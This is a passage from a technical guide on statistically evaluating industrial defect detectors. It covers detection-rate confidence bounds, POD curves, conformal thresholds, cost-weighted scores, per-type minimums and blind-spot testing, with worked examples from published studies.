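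Larger flaws aren't always easier to find. Iowa State University's teaching page *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* gives the example of a crack so wide that the dye meant to reveal it runs back out. A box detector could have a similar problem with a crack that crosses the whole image, since one-stage detectors tend to break long defects into pieces. The usual formula can't represent this because its predicted detection rate always rises with size when b1 is positive. The raw detection rates for each size band would show any such drop.

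A detection curve for one defect type does not show how well a detector finds another, and pooling types can be worse than having no curve. The Department of Defense demonstrates this with real inspections of four disks. Fitting one curve to all the data gave an a90 of 60 mils (thousandths of an inch), or 1.5 mm, and an a90/95 of 132 mils, or 3.4 mm. But the individual disks' curves lay so far apart that hardly any fell within the confidence limits. An analysis that allowed for the differences between disks gave the same a90 but an a90/95 of 788 mils, about 20 mm. The larger sample had made the average more precise, but the average still did not describe any of the disks. A combined curve for cracks, corrosion pits and scratches would have the same problem.

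Finally, some defects have no well-defined size to plot. A bolt is either missing or present. Corrosion has an extent, but its edges are vague, and two patches of equal area can differ greatly in depth. The handbook requires a size that people can measure unambiguously, and flaws of the same measured size must produce similar responses. It names corrosion as a difficult case.

### What a90/95 leaves out

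Even a well-estimated a90/95 doesn't give the risk from flaws that remain in a structure after inspection. Berens and Hovey object that it leaves the chance of missing a longer crack entirely unknown. Their alternative combines the whole POD curve with the sizes of the cracks that are present:

H(a) = ∫ₐ^∞ (1 − POD(x)) f(x) dx

Here f(x) is the distribution of crack sizes before the inspection, and H(a) is the probability that a crack longer than a is still there afterwards, assuming that the owner repairs every crack found. To see the effect, take the example curve with its a90 of 2.1 mm and apply it to two fleets, each with 1,000 cracks:

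| Crack size | Chance of a miss | Cracks in new fleet | Expected misses | Cracks in old fleet | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 89% | 900 | 800 | 400 | 356 |
| 1 mm | 50% | 90 | 45 | 300 | 150 |
| 2 mm | 11% | 9 | 1.0 | 200 | 22 |
| 3 mm | 3.6% | 1 | 0.04 | 80 | 2.9 |
| 5 mm | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |

Both fleets are inspected with the same detector, so a90 and a90/95 are the same for both. But the detector misses about one crack of 2 mm or longer in the new fleet and about 25 in the old one. The overall detection rate is misleading because it is higher for the old fleet (47%) than for the new one (15%).

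Nobody knows f(x) exactly, because cracks that inspectors missed don't appear in the records. Berens and Hovey call f(x) the minimum extra information that could connect inspection to structural failure, and they work with several plausible distributions instead of one. They add that cracks of the same length can have very different chances of detection, and that the 90/95 length could change radically by chance alone in simulated repeats of an experiment. A team that reports a90/95 should therefore also publish the fitted coefficients and the raw hits and misses, so that others can calculate H(a) for their own structures.

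### Reporting severity grades

When a defect has no usable size, a team can sort the test examples into severity grades and report the detection rate for each. Engineers who know the structure should define the grades before the test. The grades should describe consequences, ideally the action that each defect would require. Whoever grades the examples should not see the detector's output, because they might be tempted to grade a missed defect as minor.

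Suppose a team tests a detector on 320 images of missing bolts, one in each:

| Grade | Example | Examples | Missed | Detection rate | Lower limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Bolt missing from a cover plate | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Repair at next service | One bolt missing from a joint with spare strength | 60 | 2 | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| Stop use | Two neighbouring bolts missing from a load-bearing joint | 60 | 5 | 91.7% | 83.3% |
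| All | | 320 | 11 | 96.6% | |

The detector's overall detection rate is 96.6%, but it does worst on the grade where a miss could be fatal. For that grade, the test results are consistent with a miss rate of nearly 17%. The confidence limits come from the exact binomial method, which ASTM recommends for false-call rates and which works for any count of yes-or-no results. The Department of Defense handbook lists the limits for 60 and 200 trials, and a team can use them by counting misses instead of false calls. The number of examples needed for each grade is often what limits the evaluation.

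Grades are useful for cracks too, because a crack's severity depends on its position and load as well as its length. A blade manufacturer could fit one POD curve for cracks near the base and another for cracks near the tip, and compare each curve with the crack length that is dangerous in that part of the blade. If it has too few cracks to fit two curves, it can define grades by length and position together, much as American rail rules set the required action by a defect's type and measurements.

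An evaluation shouldn't number the severity grades 1, 2 and 3 and enter them into the POD formula as if they were sizes. The grades have an order, but the step from "record" to "repair" may not equal the step from "repair" to "stop use", and a smooth curve through them could hide a poor result in the worst grade. Each grade also mixes easy and hard examples. If most of the "stop use" examples are bolts missing from clean, well-lit joints, the detection rate will be too high for a dirty joint in shadow, just as a test on long cracks overstates how well a detector finds short ones.

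## How many examples of a defect type are enough?

The detection rate for a dangerous defect type is often measured on only a few examples, because such defects are rare. NASA engineers studied a database of 33,630 bolt-hole inspections done over three years, in which inspectors had found only six crack-like features. At that rate, collecting 29 would take more than 14 years. In the turbine-blade test by Malikussaid and Gohar, the two rarest types had 13 and 19 test examples, while dirt had 84.

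### The zero-miss rule

A detector that finds every crack in a small test may still miss many cracks in use. If it detects each crack independently with probability p, the chance that it finds all n cracks in a test is pⁿ.

With a true rate of 90%, a detector would find 13 cracks out of 13 about a quarter of the time, so a perfect score on 13 cracks cannot rule out a rate of 90%. Lower rates make a perfect score less likely, and at 79% the chance falls to 5%. By convention, that point is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

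pⁿ = 0.05, so lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Examples, all found | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

For more than about 20 examples, there is a shortcut: the miss rate could be as high as 3/n.

The perfect recall on the two rare turbine types is therefore consistent with a detector that misses one in five cases of missing teeth and one in seven markings. The true miss rates could be even higher, because Malikussaid and Gohar apparently chose the confidence thresholds on the same images they used to measure recall.

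NASA has based a qualification test on the row for 29. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes the test under the agency's Standard 5009B, which required inspections of fracture-critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft to reach a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. One way to show that a new method met this requirement was to inspect at least 29 specimens with flaws of a single target size and find every flaw. Finding every flaw in 28 specimens gives a lower bound of 89.9%, just below the required 90%.

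A detector that finds 95% of such flaws passes the test only 23% of the time, and one that finds 98% passes 56% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a detector has to find 99.6%. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a detector is bad, and a team that expects an occasional miss should plan a larger test.

### When the detector misses some

If the detector finds x of n cracks, the lower bound L is the detection rate that would give a result of x or better only 5% of the time:

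Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cracks out of n. When x equals n, only one term remains and the equation becomes the zero-miss rule. The equation is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method, which ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* recommends for find-or-miss results. In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(0.05, x, n − x + 1) returns L. For a two-sided 95% interval, the lower limit uses 0.025, and the upper limit is the detection rate at which finding x or fewer cracks has a 2.5% chance.

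Each miss raises the number of examples that a team needs:

| Misses in the test | To show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the production line's detector found 48 of the 50 test cracks. This detection rate of 96% is above the plant's requirement of 95%, but the lower confidence bound is only 88%, so the test doesn't show that the detector meets the requirement.

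### What breaks the arithmetic

These formulas assume that the examples are independent and that the team runs one test, planned in advance. Inspection data often violates both assumptions.

The most common problem is counting several photographs of the same crack as separate examples. According to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant structures, a team that misses one of 29 cracks cannot inspect the same specimens again and count the result as a sample of 58. Suppose a team photographs six cracks ten times each and the detector finds the crack in all 60 images. Sixty independent examples would give a lower bound of 95% on the detection rate. If the ten photographs of a crack always produce the same result, the team effectively has six examples, and the bound is 61%. The correct bound is somewhere in between, but the team can only defend 61%.

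Allowing a retest also weakens the claim. Under the procedure that ASTM describes, an inspector who misses one flaw out of 29 may try 17 new ones. Finding all 17 brings the total to 45 out of 46, which in a single test would show a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. But because the inspector has two ways to pass, someone with a true rate of exactly 90% passes about 7% of the time, rather than the 5% that a 95% confidence level implies.

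Machine learning teams give themselves many more chances to pass than this. If a team retrains its detector ten times and each version truly finds 90% of cracks, there is a 38% chance that at least one version will find 29 out of 29, assuming a fresh set of cracks for each test. Reusing the same 29 cracks makes the results more alike, but it also lets the team tune the detector to those cracks, and no formula corrects for that.

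The lowest-scoring defect type in a long table often scores low partly by chance. If a detector's true detection rate is 90% for each of ten types, and the test has 20 examples of each, there is a 76% chance that at least one type will score 80% or lower. A team that then spends a month improving that type will probably see its score rise on the next test, even if the work had no effect. To avoid this, the team can name its critical types before the test and check any surprising result on new examples. If it wants to claim a detection rate of at least 90% for all ten types at once, with 95% confidence that every claim is true, a simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by ten. Each type then needs 51 examples without a miss, instead of the 29 needed to make the claim for a single type.

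### Average precision with a handful of examples

AP is even less stable than the detection rate, because it also depends on how the false positives rank. Suppose a detector finds all n cracks in a test but gives its highest confidence to one false crack. With the usual smoothing of the precision-recall curve, AP is then

AP = n / (n + 1)

Average precision (AP) is 0.99 with 100 cracks, 0.90 with nine and 0.67 with two, even though the detector makes the same single mistake each time. Oksuz and colleagues attribute the problem to having few points on the precision-recall curve, which leaves long gaps for smoothing to fill. They consider AP problematic for types with few examples, and cite the LVIS dataset, where the typical kind of object had nine examples in a 5,000-image subset.

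The binomial formula does not apply to AP, because AP isn't a simple proportion. A team can estimate its uncertainty by resampling, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. List the specimens (parts, blades or lengths of rail) in the test set.
2. Draw the same number of specimens at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the images of each specimen drawn, and calculate AP for each type.
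4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole specimens keeps photographs of the same crack together, whereas drawing single images would treat those photographs as independent and give a range that is too narrow. To compare two detectors, the team should score both on the same draws and look at the difference in their scores.

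Resampling fails when examples are very scarce. If only three specimens have cracks, about 5% of the draws will contain no cracks, and software that leaves absent types out of the mean will then report a higher mAP. Drawing the cracked specimens separately from the others prevents this, but three cracked specimens still cannot represent the variety of real cracks. Resampling also fails for a perfect score. If the detector found 13 out of 13 defects, every draw gives 100%, so the range has no width. The exact binomial method gives a lower limit of 79%.

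### Are scores by type too noisy to use?

Averaging over all defect types gives a steadier figure because it mixes the few cracks with many stains, so it provides no more information about cracks. An uncertain result from a small sample can still be enough to reject a detector. If a detector finds three out of ten cracks, the one-sided upper limit on its detection rate is 61%, which is too low for almost any safety purpose. Ten examples are too few, however, to prove that a good detector is safe.

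Reporting the interval next to the score addresses much of the objection. "100% (13 of 13, lower bound 79%)" takes little more room than "100%", and a reader won't mistake it for a guarantee.

A team can also group defect types by consequence. Suppose a test has 12 cracks, 10 broken fasteners and 9 split layers, all of which would take the part out of service, and the detector finds all 31. The lower bounds on the detection rate are 78%, 74% and 72% for the separate types, and 91% for the group. The group bound applies only to that mix of defects, so it could be too high if cracks are harder to find than the other two types and make up a larger share of the defects in service.

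Splitting the data by defect size increases the number of examples needed. According to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, engineers in the 1970s tried to estimate detection separately for each band of crack sizes, but gave up because they needed too many cracked specimens. Five bands of 29 cracks each would require 145 cracks, while fitting one probability of detection (POD) curve to all sizes requires about 60.

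Measured signals carry more information than hits and misses. Koshti and colleagues developed a method for cases with fewer than 29 flawed specimens, with tables for as few as ten. It takes the average signal from flaws of the target size and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, using a larger multiple for smaller samples. If the alarm threshold is below this value, the test has shown 90% detection with 95% confidence. The method assumes that the signals follow a known distribution, rise with flaw size and do not saturate. An object detector's confidence scores may break all three assumptions, since they are capped at 1 and often cluster near it, so a team should check the assumptions before using the method.

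Testing for longer is the simplest remedy, but at the rate in the bolt-hole database it would take a single operator well over a decade. Companies with many sites can pool their finds. Cracks collected this way are a biased sample, because the test set will not include those that every earlier inspection missed.

### Real, artificial and virtual flaws

Making or buying parts with known flaws and mixing them with sound ones is faster than waiting for defects to occur. Machined notches are a poor substitute for real cracks, partly because they are expected to vary less from one to the next (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022, *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*). Results on 29 nearly identical notches therefore give little evidence of how well a detector would find 29 different cracks. Growing real cracks is expensive, and Koshti and colleagues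 say that even 29 simulated flaws are difficult to produce for many NASA applications.

Virtual flaws are a cheaper alternative. Virkkunen and colleagues used software to isolate a crack's signal by comparing a cracked area with a sound one point by point, then scaled the signal down and moved it to new locations. They produced 20,000 training and validation images this way.

The network might have learned to spot traces of the editing instead of the cracks. To guard against this, the researchers also copied undamaged areas to new positions, so that edited images did not always contain a crack. Anyone who pastes photographed cracks onto clean images of steel needs a similar control, because a pasted edge or a mismatch in lighting can be easier to detect than the crack.

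Virtual flaws can vary a crack's position, background and apparent size, but they don't add new cracks. The network's perfect score on 86 cracks would give a lower bound of 97% on its detection rate if the cracks were independent. Because all 86 came from three physical cracks, the bound is 37%. Virkkunen and colleagues note that an ASTM standard requires 30 cracks chiefly to capture natural variation. A sensible rule is to use virtual flaws freely for training and for studying the effect of the background, but to count only the original flaws when calculating a bound.

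### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control turns a limited set of examples into an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. It works with any detector and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* applies it to object detection, using images that the detector did not train on:

1. Choose the largest acceptable average miss rate, α.
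2. For a given threshold, calculate the loss on each calibration image, which is the share of its real defects that the detector misses.
3. Find the highest threshold that satisfies

(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images. The added 1 stands for the next image, on which the method assumes the worst case, that the detector misses everything.

On the production line with 50 cracks, one per image, and a target of α = 5%, the threshold of 0.10 misses two cracks and gives (2 + 1) / 51 = 5.9%, which is above the target. Of the four thresholds the team tried, only 0.05 meets the target, with one miss and a result of 3.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would raise the time spent checking false crack calls from 8.3 to 25 hours per shift, although an untested threshold between the two might also meet the target with less checking time.

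Even with no misses, the left side cannot fall below 1 / (n + 1), so the method needs at least 9 examples for a 10% miss rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. The zero-miss rule needs 29, 59 and 299 for the same rates. Conformal risk control needs fewer because it limits only the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that a team might have drawn, and the miss rate for a particular set can be higher. If a team has 19 cracks and sets the threshold just below the lowest score, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. With 59 cracks and the threshold set the same way, the chance of a miss rate above 5% falls to 5%, which is the same guarantee that the zero-miss rule gives.

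The guarantee holds only if the detector can find every defect at some threshold. If it never draws a box on 3 of the 50 cracks, no threshold can meet a 5% target. The calibration examples must also come from the same source as future ones, so if the threshold is calibrated on seeded notches, the guarantee applies only to such notches.

### A guarantee for each type

A guarantee for all defects together can hold while the detector misses most of the cracks, for the same reason that pooled recall can stay high. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) show this problem with weather instead of defect types in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They allowed a YOLOv8 model to miss 20% of the objects in road images. With a single threshold for all weather, the model missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each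 kind of weather, the miss rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4% in all conditions, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Guaranteeing recall produced many more false alarms on a second collection of road images. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would overwhelm any inspector. Taylor and colleagues found that, outside medicine, published work on conformal detection does not report how many false alarms come with a recall guarantee. Their medical example is a lung-scan study with 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, and 118 for a set on which the readers agreed less. An inspection team should ask for the false alarm rate before it accepts a guarantee. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection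 with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses the same approach to let users set the false negative rate for flaws on metal surfaces.

The minimum numbers apply to each defect type separately, so a 5% limit on ten types takes at least 19 images of each. If each type has its own threshold, the line also has to know which one to use. Taylor and colleagues had this problem when their software could not reliably recognise fog from the camera image, and an inspection line has it when its detector labels a crack as a scratch. A team can avoid it by finding the threshold each true type needs, counting boxes with any label, and applying the lowest of these thresholds to every box. Each type then stays within its limit, but the line has to handle all the false calls that the hardest type's threshold lets through.

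## Can one weighted score do the job?

A factory usually installs one detector, so it has to use the table of detection rates by defect type, with confidence limits, to choose between candidates. If one is better on scratches and another on cracks, someone has to decide how much detecting each type matters relative to the other. A weighted score sets those weights in advance.

### Why people want one number

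Tables of scores rarely have a clear winner. If two detectors are equally good and the result on each defect type is a coin toss, one of them will lead on all ten types in only about one test in 500. The rest of the time, a supplier can quote the types on which its product leads. On the GC10-DET steel images, the modified YOLOv9 beat the standard version on six types and lost on four, so either side could have used the same table to support its detector. A formula that everyone accepts before the test prevents this selective quoting.

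Training software also needs a single value to decide which version of a detector to keep, and reading a separate table for each of several hundred training settings is impractical. Oksuz and colleagues point out that tools for diagnosing errors give useful detail but can't replace a metric because they don't produce a single performance value.

Competitions need an order too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*, describe a contest to find seven types of defect on semiconductor wafers. The organisers ranked 14 teams by

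score = 0.3 × localisation + 0.3 × classification + 0.4 × screening

The localisation score is the mean IoU, the classification score is F1 averaged over defect types, and the screening score combines recall with the share of clean images that the system does not flag. Screening has the largest weight because the organisers consider false alarms the priority in industry. The winner scored 0.806. The team with the best localisation score, 0.772, finished second from last because its screening score was only 0.255.

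The weights affected some of the rankings. The third and fourth teams scored 0.717 and 0.701, but would have tied at 0.686 with equal weights. One team attributed most of its gains to tuning its confidence thresholds to the metric, especially the screening part. Such tuning helps a factory only if the metric matches what the factory needs.

The choice of metric can also make the same model look excellent or poor. In *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026), one model that labels sewer images got 97% of its individual yes-or-no label decisions right, while random guessing got 88% right. The model got all the labels right on only 70% of images. Its mAP was 0.56 and its class-averaged F1 was 0.41.

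### Weighting types by economic impact

*Sewer-ML* (Haurum and Moeslund, 2021) provides 1.3 million images from Danish sewer inspections and a score that accounts for the cost of each defect. The task is image classification, which means naming the defects in an image without drawing boxes, but the same score would work for a box detector.

The first step is to calculate an F2 score for each defect type:

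F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F2 of 0.78. Swapping the two values lowers F2 to 0.55 but leaves F1 at 0.64. F2 gives one missed defect the same weight as four false positives. Haurum and Moeslund favour recall because a missed defect can leave a faulty pipe in the ground, whereas a person checks every reported defect before anyone decides to renovate.

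The second step averages the F2 scores using class-importance weights (CIW):

F2-CIW = sum of (weight × F2) / sum of weights

The weights come from the Danish inspection standard, in which professionals scored each defect type by its economic consequences. Haurum and Moeslund divided each score by the largest. Cracks, breaks and collapses have a weight of 1.00, cuts made to reconnect side pipes 0.90, displaced joints 0.64 and settled deposits 0.08.

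Normal pipes have no weight in F2-CIW, so a model could get a respectable score by reporting defects everywhere. One older method that Haurum and Moeslund tested did roughly that and scored 41.7%. They therefore also report the F1 score for normal pipes, which was 3.6% for this method.

Their own benchmark reached an F2-CIW of 55.11% and a normal-pipe F1 of 90.94%. In *Vision Transformer-Based Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Multi-Label Sewer Defect Classification*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised these to 65.68% and 92.68%, the best result on the public leaderboard. Two of their smaller models had a slightly higher F2-CIW (66.63% and 65.73%) but a lower normal-pipe F1 (88.24% and 89.53%). Choosing among the three therefore requires deciding how much weight to give normal-pipe F1.

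Cracks, breaks and collapses count as one type, which gets 15% of the total weight, compared with 6% in a plain average of the 17 types. This is still too little, because a model that never recognised a crack, break or collapse could score 85%, and one that also missed every reconnection cut could score 72%, which is above the best published result. Both types were among the lowest-scoring in 2021. Nobody outside the competition can check how much scores on them have improved since, because the organisers keep the test labels secret. Fang and colleagues say this prevented them from analysing errors by type.

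### Putting a price on each error

F2 has another restriction. It sets a miss equal to four false positives for every type, whether the miss is a collapse or a layer of silt. Expected cost avoids this by giving each kind of error its own price. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines it as the average cost over the test samples and advises setting the prices with experts in the task. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) strongly recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores. For an inspection line, the total is

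cost = sum over types of (defects × miss rate × cost of a miss) + false calls × cost of a false call

Suppose that every 10,000 parts include 100 stains, 100 scratches and 2 cracks. A missed stain or scratch costs 10, and a missed crack costs 50,000. A plant is choosing between two detectors, E and F:

| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Stains found | 99% | 82% |
| Scratches found | 99% | 82% |
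| Cracks found | 60% | 90% |
| Mean detection rate | 86.0% | 84.7% |
| Cost of missed stains and scratches | 20 | 360 |
| Cost of missed cracks | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Total cost of misses | 40,020 | 10,360 |

E has the higher mean, but its misses cost almost four times as much as F's. If c is the cost of a missed crack, the two totals are equal when 20 + 0.8c = 360 + 0.2c, which gives c ≈ 567. Above that, F's total is lower.

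False calls change the comparison. If E raises 200 false calls per 10,000 parts, F raises 1,500, and each costs 5 to check, the totals become 41,020 and 17,860. F is still cheaper, but the break-even cost of a missed crack rises from 567 to 11,400:

| Cost of a missed crack | Total for E | Total for F |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,820 | 8,060 |
| 11,400 | 10,140 | 10,140 |
| 50,000 | 41,020 | 17,860 |
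| 500,000 | 401,020 | 107,860 |

The plant only has to decide whether the cost of a missed crack is above or below 11,400, and it can do that without knowing the exact cost. The decision is easy if a crack can destroy an engine. *Elaboration on Two Points*, a 2006 comment on classifier research, recommends plotting expected cost over all combinations of error costs and defect rates, so that readers can see where one classifier beats another.

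The defect rate matters as much as the prices. If cracks were ten times rarer, E would cost 5,020 and F 8,860, so E would be cheaper even at 50,000 per missed crack. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of defects than a production line does. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* therefore recommends measuring error rates on the test data as it stands and multiplying them by the proportions expected in practice.

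The defect rate can change which model gets the better weighted score. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of a vision-language model on photographs of power-line parts. Without extra training, the smaller model called 70% of the normal parts defective but never called a defective part normal. The larger one raised false alarms on only 0.6% of normal parts but passed 63% of the defective ones. In the test images, where 37.9% of the parts were defective, the smaller model scored better once a miss counted as more than 1.8 false alarms. At a defect rate of 1%, a miss would have to count as more than 109 false alarms for that to happen.

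Those ratios include no penalty when the model declines to judge a part, and the smaller model declined on 20% of the defective parts. When Zhang and colleagues gave each resulting manual review the same weight as a false alarm, the ratios rose to 2.7 and 147.5. The score for an inspection system that sends doubtful images to a person also needs a weight for those reviews.

The cost of a slow detector can decide which one a bakery chooses. Piovano, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scenario decision framework for AI model selection in food visual inspection*, priced four problems on a cracker production line: good crackers thrown away, cracked ones missed, over-baked ones missed, and production time lost when the detector can't keep up. Three versions of YOLO had mAP50 values between 0.963 and 0.976, so mAP barely separated them.

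For a high-volume factory that must process 50 images a second, YOLOv11 was the cheapest, at €2,698 per batch. YOLOv8 cost €2,810, including about €133 for lost time, because it processed only about 40 images a second. For a premium brand with a slower line, YOLOv8 was the cheapest, at €3,446. For a small producer, the two models' costs were €5 apart, which means little with only 40 test images. The prices were assumed, not taken from a real factory's accounts.

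### Where weighted scores go wrong

The weights in a combined score look precise but rest on judgement. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (Thrainer, 2026) tested models that mark defects pixel by pixel in sewers and in culverts, the pipes that carry water under roads. Civil engineers set the weights. Roots growing into the pipe have a weight of 1.00, against 0.36 in the Danish scheme. Cracks, which are closed, also have 1.00, while fractures, which have a visible gap, have only 0.71. The weights for deformation and for joints match the Danish ones to four decimal places, so someone probably copied them. Any of these choices may be defensible, but the final score doesn't show them.

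The way a score combines its parts can also undo the weights. Thrainer uses a weighted IoU, which adds up the weighted pixels shared by the predictions and the labels and divides by the weighted pixels that they cover together. With extra altered training images, one model reached 67.71%, although its IoU on cracks, which have the highest possible weight, was only 35%. A hole that covers 2,000 pixels has 20 times the influence of a crack that covers 100, even though both types have a weight of 1.00. (An IoU of 35% doesn't mean that the model missed 65% of the cracks, since thin shapes lose overlap easily.)

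Symmetric penalties are another problem. Teams in the wafer contest's second track graded each defect from "Acceptable" to "Gross NG" (not good), and 60% of the score came from quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement whose penalty grows with the square of the distance between grades. Passing a gross defect as acceptable counts nine times as much as being one grade off. Grading an acceptable blemish as gross carries the same penalty, even though it wastes a part without endangering anyone.

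Giving cracks more weight doesn't stop high detection rates on other defect types from making up for missed cracks. Suppose cracks get half of the total weight. A detector that finds 70% of cracks and 100% of other defects scores 85%, while one that finds 90% of cracks and 79% of other defects scores 84.5%.

Heavy weights also magnify the uncertainty from rare defect types. Cracks account for 97.5% of detector E's total cost, and they have the fewest test examples. If F found 18 of 20 test cracks, one more or one fewer would change its expected cost by 5,000, about 14 times the cost of all the stains and scratches it misses. The lower confidence bound on that detection rate is 72%, which would raise F's total from 17,860 to about 36,000, so reporting the total without a range would understate its uncertainty.

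### A minimum for each type, then a ranking

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, deals with the same problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a wrong amount is much worse than a misspelt word. Lonkar calls scores that let strengths offset weaknesses "compensatory" and adds acceptance gates that no overall score can buy back. Each critical kind of error has its own limit, and the upper confidence bound on the error rate has to stay below it. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests, but its logic carries over to inspection:

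1. Before the test, set a minimum detection rate for each dangerous defect type or severity grade, and a maximum number of false calls.
2. Reject every detector whose lower confidence bound on any of these types is below the minimum, or that raises too many false calls.
3. Rank the remaining detectors by expected cost, or by mAP if nobody can agree on prices.

If the minimum for cracks is 70%, F passes because its lower bound is 72%, and E fails. If the minimum is 85%, both fail, and the plant has no acceptable detector yet. A ranking can't show this, because some detector always comes first. The order of the steps also matters, because a plant that ranked by mean detection rate and then checked only the winner would reject E and might never look at F.

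The best argument against minimums is that savings elsewhere can sometimes justify a missed defect. If a missed crack costs 50,000, then saving 60,000 elsewhere is worth one more missed crack, and a minimum could force the plant to choose the more expensive detector. This reasoning works for crackers, but few people would accept the trade for a turbine blade at any price, and an average over many parts hides the fact that a single failure can kill people.

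Minimums also have drawbacks. A detector just below the line fails while a nearly identical one passes. If a good detector has a 98% chance of passing each of ten minimums, and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 82% of the time, so a plant should set minimums only for defect types that are dangerous to miss. Choosing a minimum takes judgement, as choosing a weight does, but engineers can discuss it in concrete terms. If two in every 10,000 parts are cracked, a detector that finds 90% of cracks lets through, on average, one cracked part for every 50,000 inspected. It is easier to decide whether that is acceptable than to decide how many missed stains are as bad as one missed crack.

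## Which tests find failures that a per-type table misses?

A detector can meet the minimum detection rate for cracks and still miss most cracks of one kind, because the rate for a defect type is an average. Suppose a railway tests a detector on 100 cracks, and it finds 84 of the 85 on dry rail and 6 of the 15 on wet rail. The table shows 90% for cracks, but the rate on wet rail is 40%.

Images of wet rail are a subgroup, a part of the test data that is scored separately. They are also a blind spot for this detector, meaning that it fails on them much more often than its reported scores suggest. Small or faint defects, defects at the edge of the image, and images from one site or camera can be blind spots too.

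In 2020 the medical imaging researchers Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues named the problem hidden stratification. In one of their examples, software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, than on patients without one. It was therefore weakest on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis mattered most. A crack detector could similarly learn to rely on chalk marks if inspectors had circled the cracks before anyone photographed them.

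### Scores by size and position

The easiest test needs no new images, because the labelled boxes already record each defect's size and position. In *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) scored a circuit-board detector this way. Photographs of whole boards can be almost 6,000 pixels wide, and shrinking them to the 640 by 640 pixels that YOLO models commonly take can reduce a defect to a few pixels. The team instead cut each photograph into 640-pixel tiles, trained a small YOLO12 model on such tiles and ran it on one tile at a time.

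The table gives the results for a test set with 267 defects. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Distance from defect's centre to nearest tile edge | Defects | Found with tiles side by side | Found with overlapping tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 pixels | 23 | 6 (26%) | 16 (70%) |
| 16 to 32 pixels | 24 | 13 (54%) | 13 (54%) |
| More than 32 pixels | 220 | 183 (83%) | 180 (82%) |
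| All | 267 | 202 (76%) | 209 (78%) |

When each board image was split into side-by-side tiles, the detector missed 17 of the 23 defects closest to a tile edge, where each tile may show only part of the defect. It found 15 of those 23 when given the whole board image shrunk to 1,280 pixels, so the tiling caused many of the misses. A table by defect type would hardly reveal this problem, because the 17 misses could be spread over six types with about 45 test examples each.

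mAP50 barely registers the improvement either. Overlapping the tiles by 128 pixels raised recall near the edges from 26% to 70%, but mAP50 rose only from 0.707 to 0.720. Someone who looked only at mAP50 might have decided that the overlap wasn't worth the extra time, since it raised processing from 330 to 446 milliseconds per board. On a second collection of boards, the overlap raised recall near the edges from 22 of 35 defects to all 35.

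The results for small defects are less certain. The team counted a defect as small if it would cover less than 64 square pixels (8 by 8) after the board image was shrunk to 640 pixels. The tiled detector found 6 of 13 small defects in the first collection and all 18 in the second. With only 13 examples, the true detection rate for the first collection could be anywhere from 19% to 75%.

The paper also reports that the detector missed all 13 small defects when given whole boards, but it had trained only on tiles. A version trained on whole boards reached an mAP50 of 0.697, close to the tiled detector's 0.722, though the paper doesn't report how many small defects that version found. The 13 misses therefore exaggerate the weakness of inspecting whole boards.

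Scoring by size and position takes almost no extra work, and a program can estimate a defect's contrast from the image. Scoring by wetness, site or camera requires someone to record these details, ideally when the photograph is taken, because adding them to old images is slow.

### Damaging the images on purpose

A second test measures how the detector copes with worse images than those in the test set:

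1. Fix the trained detector and its alarm thresholds.
2. Copy the test images and add one kind of damage, such as blur, glare, noise or heavy compression, at several strengths.
3. For each defect type, count the defects that the detector found in the clean images and lost in the damaged ones. Count the new false calls as well.

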